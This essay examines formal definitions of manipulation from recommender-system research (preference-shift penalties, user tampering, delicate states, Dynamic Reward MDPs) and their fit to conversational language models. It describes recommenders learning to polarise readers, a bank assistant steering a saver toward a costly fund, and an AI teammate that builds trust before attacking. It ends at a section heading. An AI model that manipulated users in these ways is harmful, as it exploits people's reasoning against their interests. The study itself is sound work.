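# Applying formal definitions of manipulation from recommender systems to conversational language models

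## Manipulation, bounded rationality and the two kinds of system

Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's reasoning. A salesman manipulates a customer if he invents a deadline so that she won't stop to think, but not if he lists the product's merits and leaves her to judge. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about manipulation between people. More recently, computer scientists have tried to define it precisely enough to test software for it. They wrote most of these definitions for recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products a person sees on a platform. People now also take advice from conversational language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which influence them through argument, framing and rapport. It isn't obvious that the definitions also work for language models, and understanding why requires knowing how each kind of system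 works.

### How a recommender works

A recommender starts from a catalogue of existing items. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the work into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A step that takes little compute then cuts the remaining items, sometimes billions, down to a shortlist. A ranking model scores each shortlisted item for this user at this moment, and a final step reorders the list for secondary goals, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source.

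The ranking number does most of the work. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), most platforms compute it mainly as a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will interact with the item:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(share) + …

Suppose, for illustration, that a platform weights a click at 1 and a share at 10. An article with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An article with a 10% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a share scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so it ranks higher. The score doesn't measure whether the reader ends up better informed.

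### A news feed as a Markov decision process

A score like this treats each visit separately. A platform that hopes to keep its readers for months also has to consider what today's article does to tomorrow's visit, and the usual mathematics for that is the Markov decision process, a model of making one choice after another when the results are uncertain. *An MDP-based Recommender System* (2013) already treated recommendation this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, write the process as ⟨S, A, R, T, γ⟩. For a news feed the symbols mean the following:

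- **State** (s, from the set S): what the system has on record when it chooses. This could be a table of the reader's clicks in each news category over the last hour, six hours and day.
- **Action** (a, from the set A): the article, or fixed-size bundle of articles, that the feed shows next. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) makes this set finite and strikes out each item once the system has recommended it.
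- **Transition** (T): the probability T(s, a, s′) that showing a in state s leads to the new state s′. The reader's behaviour enters the model here.
- **Reward** (R): a number for how good a state is, usually built from clicks or likes.
- **Discount** (γ, between 0 and 1): how much a click tomorrow counts against a click now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π, is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) and so on, up to the horizon, which is the number of steps included in the sum.

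The horizon matters a good deal for manipulation. Suppose a mixed feed gets five clicks a day from a reader, while a feed of angry partisan stories gets four a day for the first ten days and eight a day after that, because the reader has acquired a taste for them. If every click counts equally (γ = 1), the mixed feed wins over a ten-day horizon, by 50 clicks to 40, but the partisan feed pulls ahead on day 14 and wins over thirty days, by 200 to 150. This can happen without anyone at the platform wanting the reader to change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender can't addict anyone in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could try to.

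The "state" in this model records the reader's behaviour but not what is in their mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet an article on federal politics would do much better with Alice. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the interests that clicks don't capture, which the articles can change but the system can't observe. More generally, a record of behaviour omits the person's cognitive state, meaning everything in them that affects how they judge outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs, emotions and trust.

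### How a conversational model works

A conversational model composes its replies as free text rather than selecting them from a catalogue, and the exchange can run for many turns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of existing material. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes this stage, for a language model, as learning to predict which words are likely to come next in text that people wrote. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant, partly through further training on chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

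In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank possible replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its replies score higher. The raters can also be AI systems. Either way, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that the usual methods reduce a nuanced judgement to a single number, and in that respect a rating resembles a click. The two-stage recipe is still in use. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, diverse datasets and then gave it substantial post-training.

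One can also write a conversation as a Markov decision process, where the state is the transcript so far, the action is the model's next message, the transition is the user's reply, and the reward is a rating. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of a hundred fragments. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and nobody has classified the rest. The Alice-and-Bob problem also returns in a worse form, because a transcript omits whatever the user thought but didn't type.

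A woman with $20,000 in savings asks her bank's assistant whether to move the money into an actively managed fund that charges 1.5% a year. The bank earns a commission on this fund and has tuned the assistant to favour it, but she knows neither fact. If both funds earned 5% a year before fees, her money would grow in twenty years to about $39,800 in this fund and about $51,100 in a plain index fund charging 0.2%. The expensive fund could still do better if its managers pick their investments well enough. So the assistant can recommend it without stating anything false, and a fact-checker might find nothing to correct.

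### Bounded rationality

This assistant's choice of words would pose little risk to a perfect reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes economists' standard picture of such a person as someone who has complete information about the options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can work out which option is best. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed replacing this figure with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He called this bounded rationality, which means reasoning under limits of time, attention, memory and computation, often by shortcuts that sometimes fail.

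Falling short of perfect reasoning isn't always a fault. The statistician Leonard Savage noted that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In that case, guessing is the sensible choice. Liu (2025), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, likewise describes everyday shortcuts, or heuristics, as adaptive but prone to bias.

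Two of them, anchoring and deference to confident speakers, matter for the saver. Anchoring pulls later estimates towards the first number mentioned. If the assistant opens with the year in which the fund returned 18%, she may settle on 12% as a cautious guess for the future, whereas a first mention of 5% would have left her near 5%. Deferring to confident people often works, because those who know a subject tend to speak about it with less hesitation. A language model can sound equally assured whether or not its advice is good, so its confidence is much weaker evidence than a person's. Liu warns that the two biases can combine in a dialogue, where a single confident answer may anchor everything after it. Liu's article sets out a research programme and reports no experiment, so the mechanism is plausible rather than measured.

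Liu also describes a decoy. A student asks for study resources and is offered a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced "platinum package" that adds little. The package is there to make the course look like the balanced choice, not to be bought. The bank's assistant could do the same by listing a third fund with a 2.5% fee.

### Beliefs and preferences

A belief is what a person takes to be true, or how likely they think it is. A preference is what they want. Expected utility theory, the economists' account of rational choice, keeps the two apart in its central formula, where the value of an option is

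V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome (belief), and each u is how much the person values that outcome (preference).

Suppose the saver thinks that the expensive fund will end up either $10,000 ahead of the index fund or $10,000 behind it. She gives "ahead" a probability of 0.3, and a gain matters to her as much as a loss of the same size. If a gain counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the move is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to her, so she stays put. The assistant could change her mind by raising her probability to 0.6, which makes the move worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Or it could leave the probability alone and talk about missed chances and timid savers until a gain matters to her three times as much as a loss, which makes the move worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 = +0.2. Both changes give the move the same value and lead her to the same choice, so anyone who saw only the choice couldn't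 tell whether the assistant had changed her probability or how much a gain matters to her.

Work on recommenders has often ignored the distinction between beliefs and preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans state in a footnote that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, which is reasonable when the only evidence is a click. The distinction matters more in a conversation about savings. We can check her estimate of 0.6 against the fund's record, but no record shows how much she ought to mind a loss. Beliefs and preferences are still not always easy to separate, and Carroll and colleagues count this difficulty among the obstacles to modelling a system's incentives.

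### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons they can weigh, as when the assistant sets out the fees and records of both funds. Deception deliberately causes a false belief, as when the assistant says the fee is 0.2%. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, as when the bank threatens to close the saver's account unless she moves the money. Manipulation leaves the person's other options open and may use only true statements, but it works through a weakness in their judgment, as when the assistant opens by mentioning the 18% year.

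These borders are disputed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) both class deception as a special case of manipulation, so by their definitions the false fee would be both. Whether manipulation must be covert is harder to settle. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must be, because someone who notices the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as counterexamples, since they are hard to miss and most people would call them manipulative.

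The encyclopedia sorts most existing theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds problems with each. For instance, a graphic photograph on a cigarette packet appeals to smokers' emotions and may tell them nothing new, but few people would call it manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) concludes that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation.

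Whether manipulation requires intent is also disputed, and this may matter most for software. DeepMind's definition refers to "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The partisan feed in the toy example did not deliberate, and its designers may not have intended to circumvent anyone's reasoning. The definition at the start of this section, influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's reasoning, leaves out intent, so it can cover a system that learned to influence people this way in training.

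### What the definitions need

The exact definitions for recommenders rely on four things: a human model (an explicit rule that predicts how a person's state and choices respond to the system's actions), a measurable state, a list of actions, and a baseline without the influence, against which to measure change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) combine these in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, assume a known rule for how preferences produce choices, learn from past clicks how the preferences move, and compare that movement with what would have happened under a random recommender. They tested this on simulated users, and each step relied on a disputable assumption, but each step could be written down.

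A conversational model comes without four things: a rule for how the user's beliefs change, a record of her initial state, a defined set of possible outputs and a baseline. It is unclear whether a definition of manipulation that depends on them can still be applied. Suppose a saver asks a bank's assistant about funds. No established rule predicts what she will believe after reading a given reply, nobody recorded her confidence or her trust in the bank beforehand, and the assistant could have sent her almost any text. A random recommender can serve as a baseline because it still shows people real articles, but a random string of words would give her nothing she could use. The reply could instead be compared with an honest assistant's, the fund's brochure or her brother-in-law's advice, and the size of the influence, perhaps even its direction, depends on that choice.

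## How manipulation is defined for recommender systems

Most formal work on recommender systems defines one of two concepts close to manipulation. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that a system causes, or that a model predicts it will cause. A system has an influence incentive when changing a person's cognitive state would increase the quantity that its training maximises. Neither is the same as exploiting someone's reasoning, but researchers can write both as formulas and compute them for a simulated feed.

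### Penalising shifts in preference

Platforms want to know how a new recommender will affect users before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) try to predict this from old interaction logs. They represent each item as a list of numbers, x, and the user's preferences as a matching list, u. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives x·u, the user's engagement with the item.

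At each step, the recommender shows a slate (a short list of items) and the user picks one. Nobody can observe u, so the method assumes a rule for how preferences produce choices:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β x·u)

The higher β is, the more reliably the user picks the best match. A neural network then takes the user's past slates and choices as input and estimates their next preferences. The choice rule turns this estimate into a predicted click, and training adjusts the network when the real click differs. The network thus learns how preferences change without any direct data on them. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the platform lets it pick a slate, simulates the user's click, adds both to the user's history and repeats the process.

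A forecast alone doesn't settle which shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good ones. They name a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, and penalise a recommender for straying from them. One safe shift is no shift at all, so that preferences stay where they started. The other is the "natural" shift that the user would undergo with a random recommender. The distance from a safe shift is

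D = sum over time of E[x·u − x·u_safe]

where x is the item that the user picked under the new recommender. D is large when people enjoy items that they wouldn't have enjoyed if their preferences had followed the safe course.

Suppose a reader starts with a preference of 0.2 for politics and 0.8 for gardening, and would drift to 0.3 and 0.7 with a random feed. A new recommender moves her to 0.9 and 0.1 and shows her a politics article. Her engagement is 0.9, but it would have been 0.3 after the natural shift, so this article adds 0.6 to D. The penalised training objective is

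current engagement + ν₁ × (engagement under initial preferences) + ν₂ × (engagement under natural preferences)

With both weights at 1, the politics article scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4. A gardening article, shown to the same reader after a natural shift, scores 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.2. If only current engagement counted, the politics article would score higher, at 0.9 compared with 0.7.

In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning but without the penalty scored 7.49 for engagement. Its choices scored −0.08 by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, while the preference scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57, respectively. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which would surely matter to a platform that depends on clicks.

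Those figures came from training and testing with the simulated users' true dynamics, which no platform has. When the researchers used the learned user model instead, the penalised recommender still ranked higher. But the estimated total for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised one was much closer (15.15 against 15.52), so the larger error was for the recommender that a platform would most need to catch. The researchers had also chosen a setting in which shifting preferences would benefit the recommender, so the experiment can't show how often this happens on real platforms.

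The method is deliberately cautious and penalizes even shifts that users welcome. For example, someone who discovers opera through good recommendations, and is glad of it, has still moved away from both safe courses.

### Causal influence diagrams

A recommender can shift preferences by accident. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find out whether training also gives it an incentive to do so. Tom Everitt and colleagues have used these diagrams to analyse the incentives of AI systems. A diagram shows the system's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if the expected reward under the best policy would change when that variable alone was set to the value it would have had after some other action. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and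 Everitt, 2022) restates a test for this incentive in diagrams with a single decision. Such a diagram allows the incentive on a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the idea to a news feed. Write A for the article, S for the recorded behaviour, R for the reward and θ for the interests that clicks don't capture. Two of the chains in their diagram are:

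- A₁ → S₂ → R₁: the reader clicks on the article and the system collects its reward.
- A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂: the article changes the reader's interests, which affect a later click and a later reward.

The designers want the system to use the upper chain, but the lower chain gives it an incentive to influence the reader's interests. Removing θ from the diagram would only hide the problem, because the articles would still affect the reader.

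A chain of arrows in a causal diagram shows only that influencing users could increase the system's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can affect users' hidden interests and would gain expected reward by doing so. They say that a system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would recommend after the same training in a world where articles had no effect on later interests. This test is exact but broad. It would also flag a feed that shows a beginner simple chess articles so that she can enjoy harder ones later.

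They then looked for the behaviour in a simulation that gave each user 30 recommendations from three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%. The system used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.

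With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the users' political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, and then it showed left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, articles that matched their existing tastes.

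This strategy can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, because its chance of being clicked is 10% instead of 40%. If seven of them raised the user to the cap, the loss would be 2.1 clicks, and the gain over the last fifteen articles would be 15 × 0.35 = 5.25. A simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, but training still settled on the polarising policy each time the researchers repeated it. Because they had written the polarisation effect into the simulation, the result shows that an ordinary learning method can find such an opportunity where one exists, but doesn't show that real feeds contain one.

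### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the incentive by cutting the chain. They call part of a state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might qualify, since it may be unethical for a platform to rank them from best to worst. The designer divides the state into a delicate part, z, and everything else, s. The system then trains on the reward it would have received if z had followed a default course that its action couldn't affect:

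choose a to maximise U(a, z_default) instead of U(a, z_a)

Here z_a is the delicate state that action a would produce. The designer can set z_default by forecasting z under a trustworthy policy, assuming a rule for how z changes naturally, or holding z at its present value.

In the earlier example, the partisan feed got more clicks than the mixed one over thirty days (200 to 150) because it changed the reader's taste. The designer can exclude clicks that depend on this change by computing the reward as if her taste had stayed the same. The partisan feed then gets four clicks a day, for a total of 120, which is fewer than the mixed feed's 150.

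The system can still respond to changes it didn't plan. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The reward is 1 for the long path and 10 for the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets the reward of 10. An agent with the person's position frozen takes the long path, because it gains nothing by pushing them. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path.

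Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty to the platform. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulation assumed that users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random recommender changed their preferences somewhat. An accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing the same topics.

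Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions. That seems less likely for someone who gets nearly all their news from one feed. Proving stability remains an open problem. Beyond a single step, experiments alone also can't identify the effects that the method requires, so the designer has to compute them in a simulation or make further assumptions.

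### Dynamic Reward MDPs

The drift in that simulation is one reason *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that includes side effects. Under this definition, a policy influences a person if the probabilities of the paths their cognitive state could take differ from those under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

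Their main concern is a harder problem. If a system changes what someone wants, should we judge the result by the old wants or the new ones? An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function, so the question never comes up. A Dynamic Reward MDP has one for each cognitive state:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the outside state from s to s′ and the cognitive state from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person would give a step if they were in cognitive state θ.

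Someone still has to decide which θ scores each step. Under the *real-time reward* objective, the person scores each step as they are at that moment:

U_RT = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

A recommender trained on clicks does roughly this, since each click comes from the user as they are when they click. Under the *initial reward* objective, the person as they were at the start scores everything:

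U_IR = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + …

The paper's main example concerns a man named Bob (no relation to the student who clicked on his friends' photos). At each step, a system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. These are the scores, with the values for doing nothing taken from a story that the paper describes as mathematically identical:

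| Who is scoring | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over H steps, doing nothing gives a total real-time reward of 10H. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. With two steps, doing nothing gives the higher total, 20 compared with 0. With three, showing conspiracy theories gives 100 compared with 30, and the gap grows with each further step. The real-time objective therefore favours converting Bob at any horizon above 2, although he would have objected at the start.

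The initial-reward objective protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him one, and would convert him again if he happened to stop believing. The objective can also push people out of the initial state whose preferences it serves. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The objective favours turning him into a poet and keeping him one, because it scores that life by the preferences he had before he experienced it.

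Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is optimal by the reward function of every cognitive state that the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous, since natural Bob would always choose inaction and converted Bob would always choose conspiracy theories. The paper compares eight objectives for such cases:

| Objective | Who scores each step | Result |
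|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Converts Bob if the horizon is above 2 |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Spares natural Bob, but makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Spares Bob, but makes Derek a poet |
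| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, with later steps ignored | Spares natural Bob, but favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer picks | Depends on picking the right version |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with all influence ruled out | Does nothing in most of the examples |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Does nothing in Bob's case |

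So each objective either permits influence that most of us would reject or tends towards doing nothing, and the privileged one leaves the decision to the designer. Changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them, that the real-time objective favours influence at a long enough horizon whenever the person's average score is higher after the change. A short horizon favours clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but loses people's trust later.

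Even if the scores are right, the argument that converting Bob is best, as the real-time objective favors, assumes that we can add up scores over time and that converted Bob's +100 is worth as much as natural Bob's −100. Natural Bob arguably should have given a much lower score, since he stood to lose his views for good, but converted Bob could then raise his own score in response, and the scores would never settle.

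In the paper's second example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example, with "tired" replacing "natural" and "nudge" replacing "show conspiracy theories". Yet many people who would not show Bob conspiracy theories would nudge Diana. If they are right in both cases, no rule based only on the numbers can give the right answer for both.

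One could object that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as Diana saying last week that she wanted to get fit. The researchers accept that their argument depends partly on this kind of omission, but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information in practice. I wouldn't add anything to the formula to distinguish the cases, because the missing facts would have to do that.

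### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary and identify a difficulty with each.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. Causal influence diagrams can reveal such incentives if someone can draw the right diagram. An incentive to manipulate is not sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Nor is it necessary, because an untrained system could, with tiny probability, manipulate someone by chance.

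**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Attributing intent in this sense doesn't imply that the system has a mind or excuse its designers. One existing definition counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. Checking the last condition requires knowing what the system predicts and values, which is hard to extract from a neural network. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would include accidents, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes once while exploring at random.

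**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether they are aware of this, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. It's also unclear whether covertness requires people to be unaware of the system's existence, its training or its method.

An action harms someone, on one definition, if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires comparing outcomes with and without the action, and judging what is good for people. Some influence is welcome. A maths tutor that had no effect on its students' beliefs would be useless, and someone might ask a recommender to get them more interested in mathematics.

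Each axis narrows the definition but adds another thing to measure. A platform could test for incentives with a diagram and a simulation, but testing for covertness requires real people, and judging harm requires an argument about values.

Carroll and colleagues also considered language models as they stood in 2023, and identified two main ways they might come to manipulate people. The models could imitate manipulative text in their training data, a problem that examining the objective alone wouldn't reveal. Or training on human feedback could reward whatever raters approve of, including an authoritative tone that leads them to accept wrong answers. Work on measuring such incentives was still preliminary, and Carroll and colleagues knew of no study that had applied causal influence diagrams to language models.

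### Changed preferences and faulty reasoning

These formalisms model what a person wants, but mostly not how well the person reasons. The 2022 method assumes that users choose at random, with probability proportional to a function of their engagement, so they make mistakes, but not the systematic ones that a manipulator could exploit. In Dynamic Reward MDPs, Carroll and colleagues combine preferences, beliefs, emotions and biases in θ because current methods for learning rewards can't separate them. For example, if someone keeps clicking on sensational headlines, such a method will infer that they like them.

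As a result, the mathematics can represent a change in Bob's scores but not the reason for it. He might have read strong evidence of a real conspiracy or watched a hundred videos that played on his fears. His scores could be the same in both cases, though by the definition used here only the videos would be manipulation. Explicit models of biased choice could help to distinguish the two cases, but these formal definitions don't include one.

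### The four required parts

For all their differences, these definitions share the four parts introduced earlier. The table shows how each one fills them in.

| | Preference-shift penalty | User tampering | Delicate states | Dynamic Reward MDPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human model** | An assumed choice rule, plus preference changes learned from logs | Arrows in a diagram, with click probabilities added for the simulation | A simulation of how the delicate state changes | Known rules for how θ changes and how each θ scores a step |
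| **State variable** | Preferences, u | Hidden interests, θ | The delicate part, z | Cognitive state, θ |
| **Set of actions** | Slates of items | Articles from three sources | Article topics | Influence or do nothing, in Bob's case |
| **Baseline** | Initial preferences or a random recommender | Training in a world where articles don't change interests | A default policy, an assumed natural change or a frozen state | The inaction policy |

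Without a human model, a platform could learn how a recommender affects people only by trying it on them. The state variable specifies which changes count. If it contained only clicks, a reader who changed her politics but clicked just as often would seem unchanged. The set of actions contains the options the system could have chosen, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploitation requires telling whether two policies chose the same action.

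The choice of baseline alone can determine how much influence a recommender is found to have. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that could represent the recommender's absence, including random recommendations, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. Suppose a reader's interest in politics rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while she uses a new recommender, and that it would also have risen to 0.5 with a chronological feed but stayed at 0.2 with no platform. The recommender's influence is then zero by the first baseline and 0.3 by the second.

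## Manipulation as exploitation of limited human reasoning

Preference shifts don't show whether a feed changed someone by giving them good reasons. Other definitions, such as the one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, start from the weaknesses in judgment that manipulation exploits. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which accepts that one act can mix manipulation with rational persuasion and that human rationality has limits. *CogManip* (2026), which tests for manipulative behaviour in multi-turn conversations, adds that the purpose of the influence is to steer people towards goals the manipulator set in advance.

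### The definition as three premises

These definitions leave open how well a person has to reason to count as unmanipulated. Combining them gives the schema below, which is a composite and not any one paper's definition. Let m be a message (or any other action by a system), H(m) the person's response to it, and R(m) the response of a reference reasoner who has the same information and the same goals. The message is manipulative if all of these hold:

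- **Shortfall:** H(m) ≠ R(m). The person responds differently from the reference reasoner.
- **Dependence:** H(m) leads to a result a, while R(m) leads to a different result, a′. The influence succeeds because of the shortfall.
- **Outcome:** S(a) > S(a′) or W(a) < W(a′), where S is the value of a result to the system and W is its value to the person.

All three premises hold for the saver whose bank's assistant opened its reply with the year the fund returned 18%. She now expects 12% a year and moves her $20,000 into the fund. A reference reasoner who read the same reply would expect about 5% and pick the cheap index fund. The bank gets its commission, and if both funds earn 5% before fees, she ends up about $11,300 worse off after twenty years.

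If she would have chosen the fund even at 5%, perhaps because her cousin manages it, the dependence premise would fail, even though her estimate would still be wrong. The outcome premise excludes a nurse who chats to a nervous patient to distract him from the needle, because the patient is better off and the nurse gains nothing.

The reference reasoner has the same information as the saver, so that ignorance doesn't count as bad reasoning, and the same goals, so that an unusual taste for risk doesn't either. Many reasoners fit this description, from one who calculates perfectly to the saver herself with a few hours and a spreadsheet, and the choice among them greatly affects what counts as bad reasoning.

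### Exploiting a learned model of human choice

The schema is easiest to apply where someone has a model of human behaviour. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using records of them playing a simple game under normal conditions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to exploit the network by pushing its choices towards a target. Finally, the adversary played against new human volunteers.

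In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, whenever their choice paid off. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often. The network had learned from 484 people. When the adversary played against 157 others, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The adversary mainly relied on timing, putting rewards on the target when the player was likely to pick it and using up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice.

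This trick worked well only on the kind of learner the adversary had trained against. An adversary trained on the human model got 55.2% from Q-learning, the algorithm in the polarisation experiment, and one trained on Q-learning got 58.1% from the human model. So exploiting people in this game, or checking whether a system does so, seems to require a fairly accurate model of people.

A second game asked people to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. It placed more of the rare ones late in the session, when earlier players had tended to make mistakes, and 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The schema fits this game well because a perfect player would make no errors, so every error is a shortfall, and the adversary's ordering accounts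 for the extra 2.2.

The case of the squares is harder to classify. Players saw only the rewards from the squares they chose. Even a perfect reasoner who assumed that each square gave rewards at a steady rate would have concluded from this evidence that the target square was better. The players fell short only if the reference reasoner would at least suspect someone of arranging the rewards.

In the last game, which involved trust, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose what share to send back. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to even out the two players' totals, also made high repayments early to build trust, but used the trust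 to reach a fair split. If "serves the system" means raising the reward that the system was trained on, both adversaries satisfy the outcome premise, and only their effect on the person's own welfare distinguishes them.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) extended this kind of attack to 25 human teams with an AI assistant. The assistant cooperated for ten rounds and then attacked the team for fifteen. When it planned the attack with a model learned from data, teams scored significantly lower than their first ten rounds predicted. With a hand-written cognitive model, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant, though only 12 teams faced that version.

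An accurate model can therefore do harm without explicitly representing any bias that a psychologist would recognise. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the weaknesses their adversaries found as implicit generalisations of the traditional cognitive biases, and leave the exact relationship to future research. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues later replaced the large network with a more interpretable one that has only four hidden units, and proposed a way to audit reward schedules for this sort of steering.

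This approach is also limited in practice because an adversary tends to push people into situations that the original data didn't include, where the model's predictions may be poor. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly for this reason, but they still needed hundreds of people to model games with a few possible moves.

### Moreish content and a well-meaning platform

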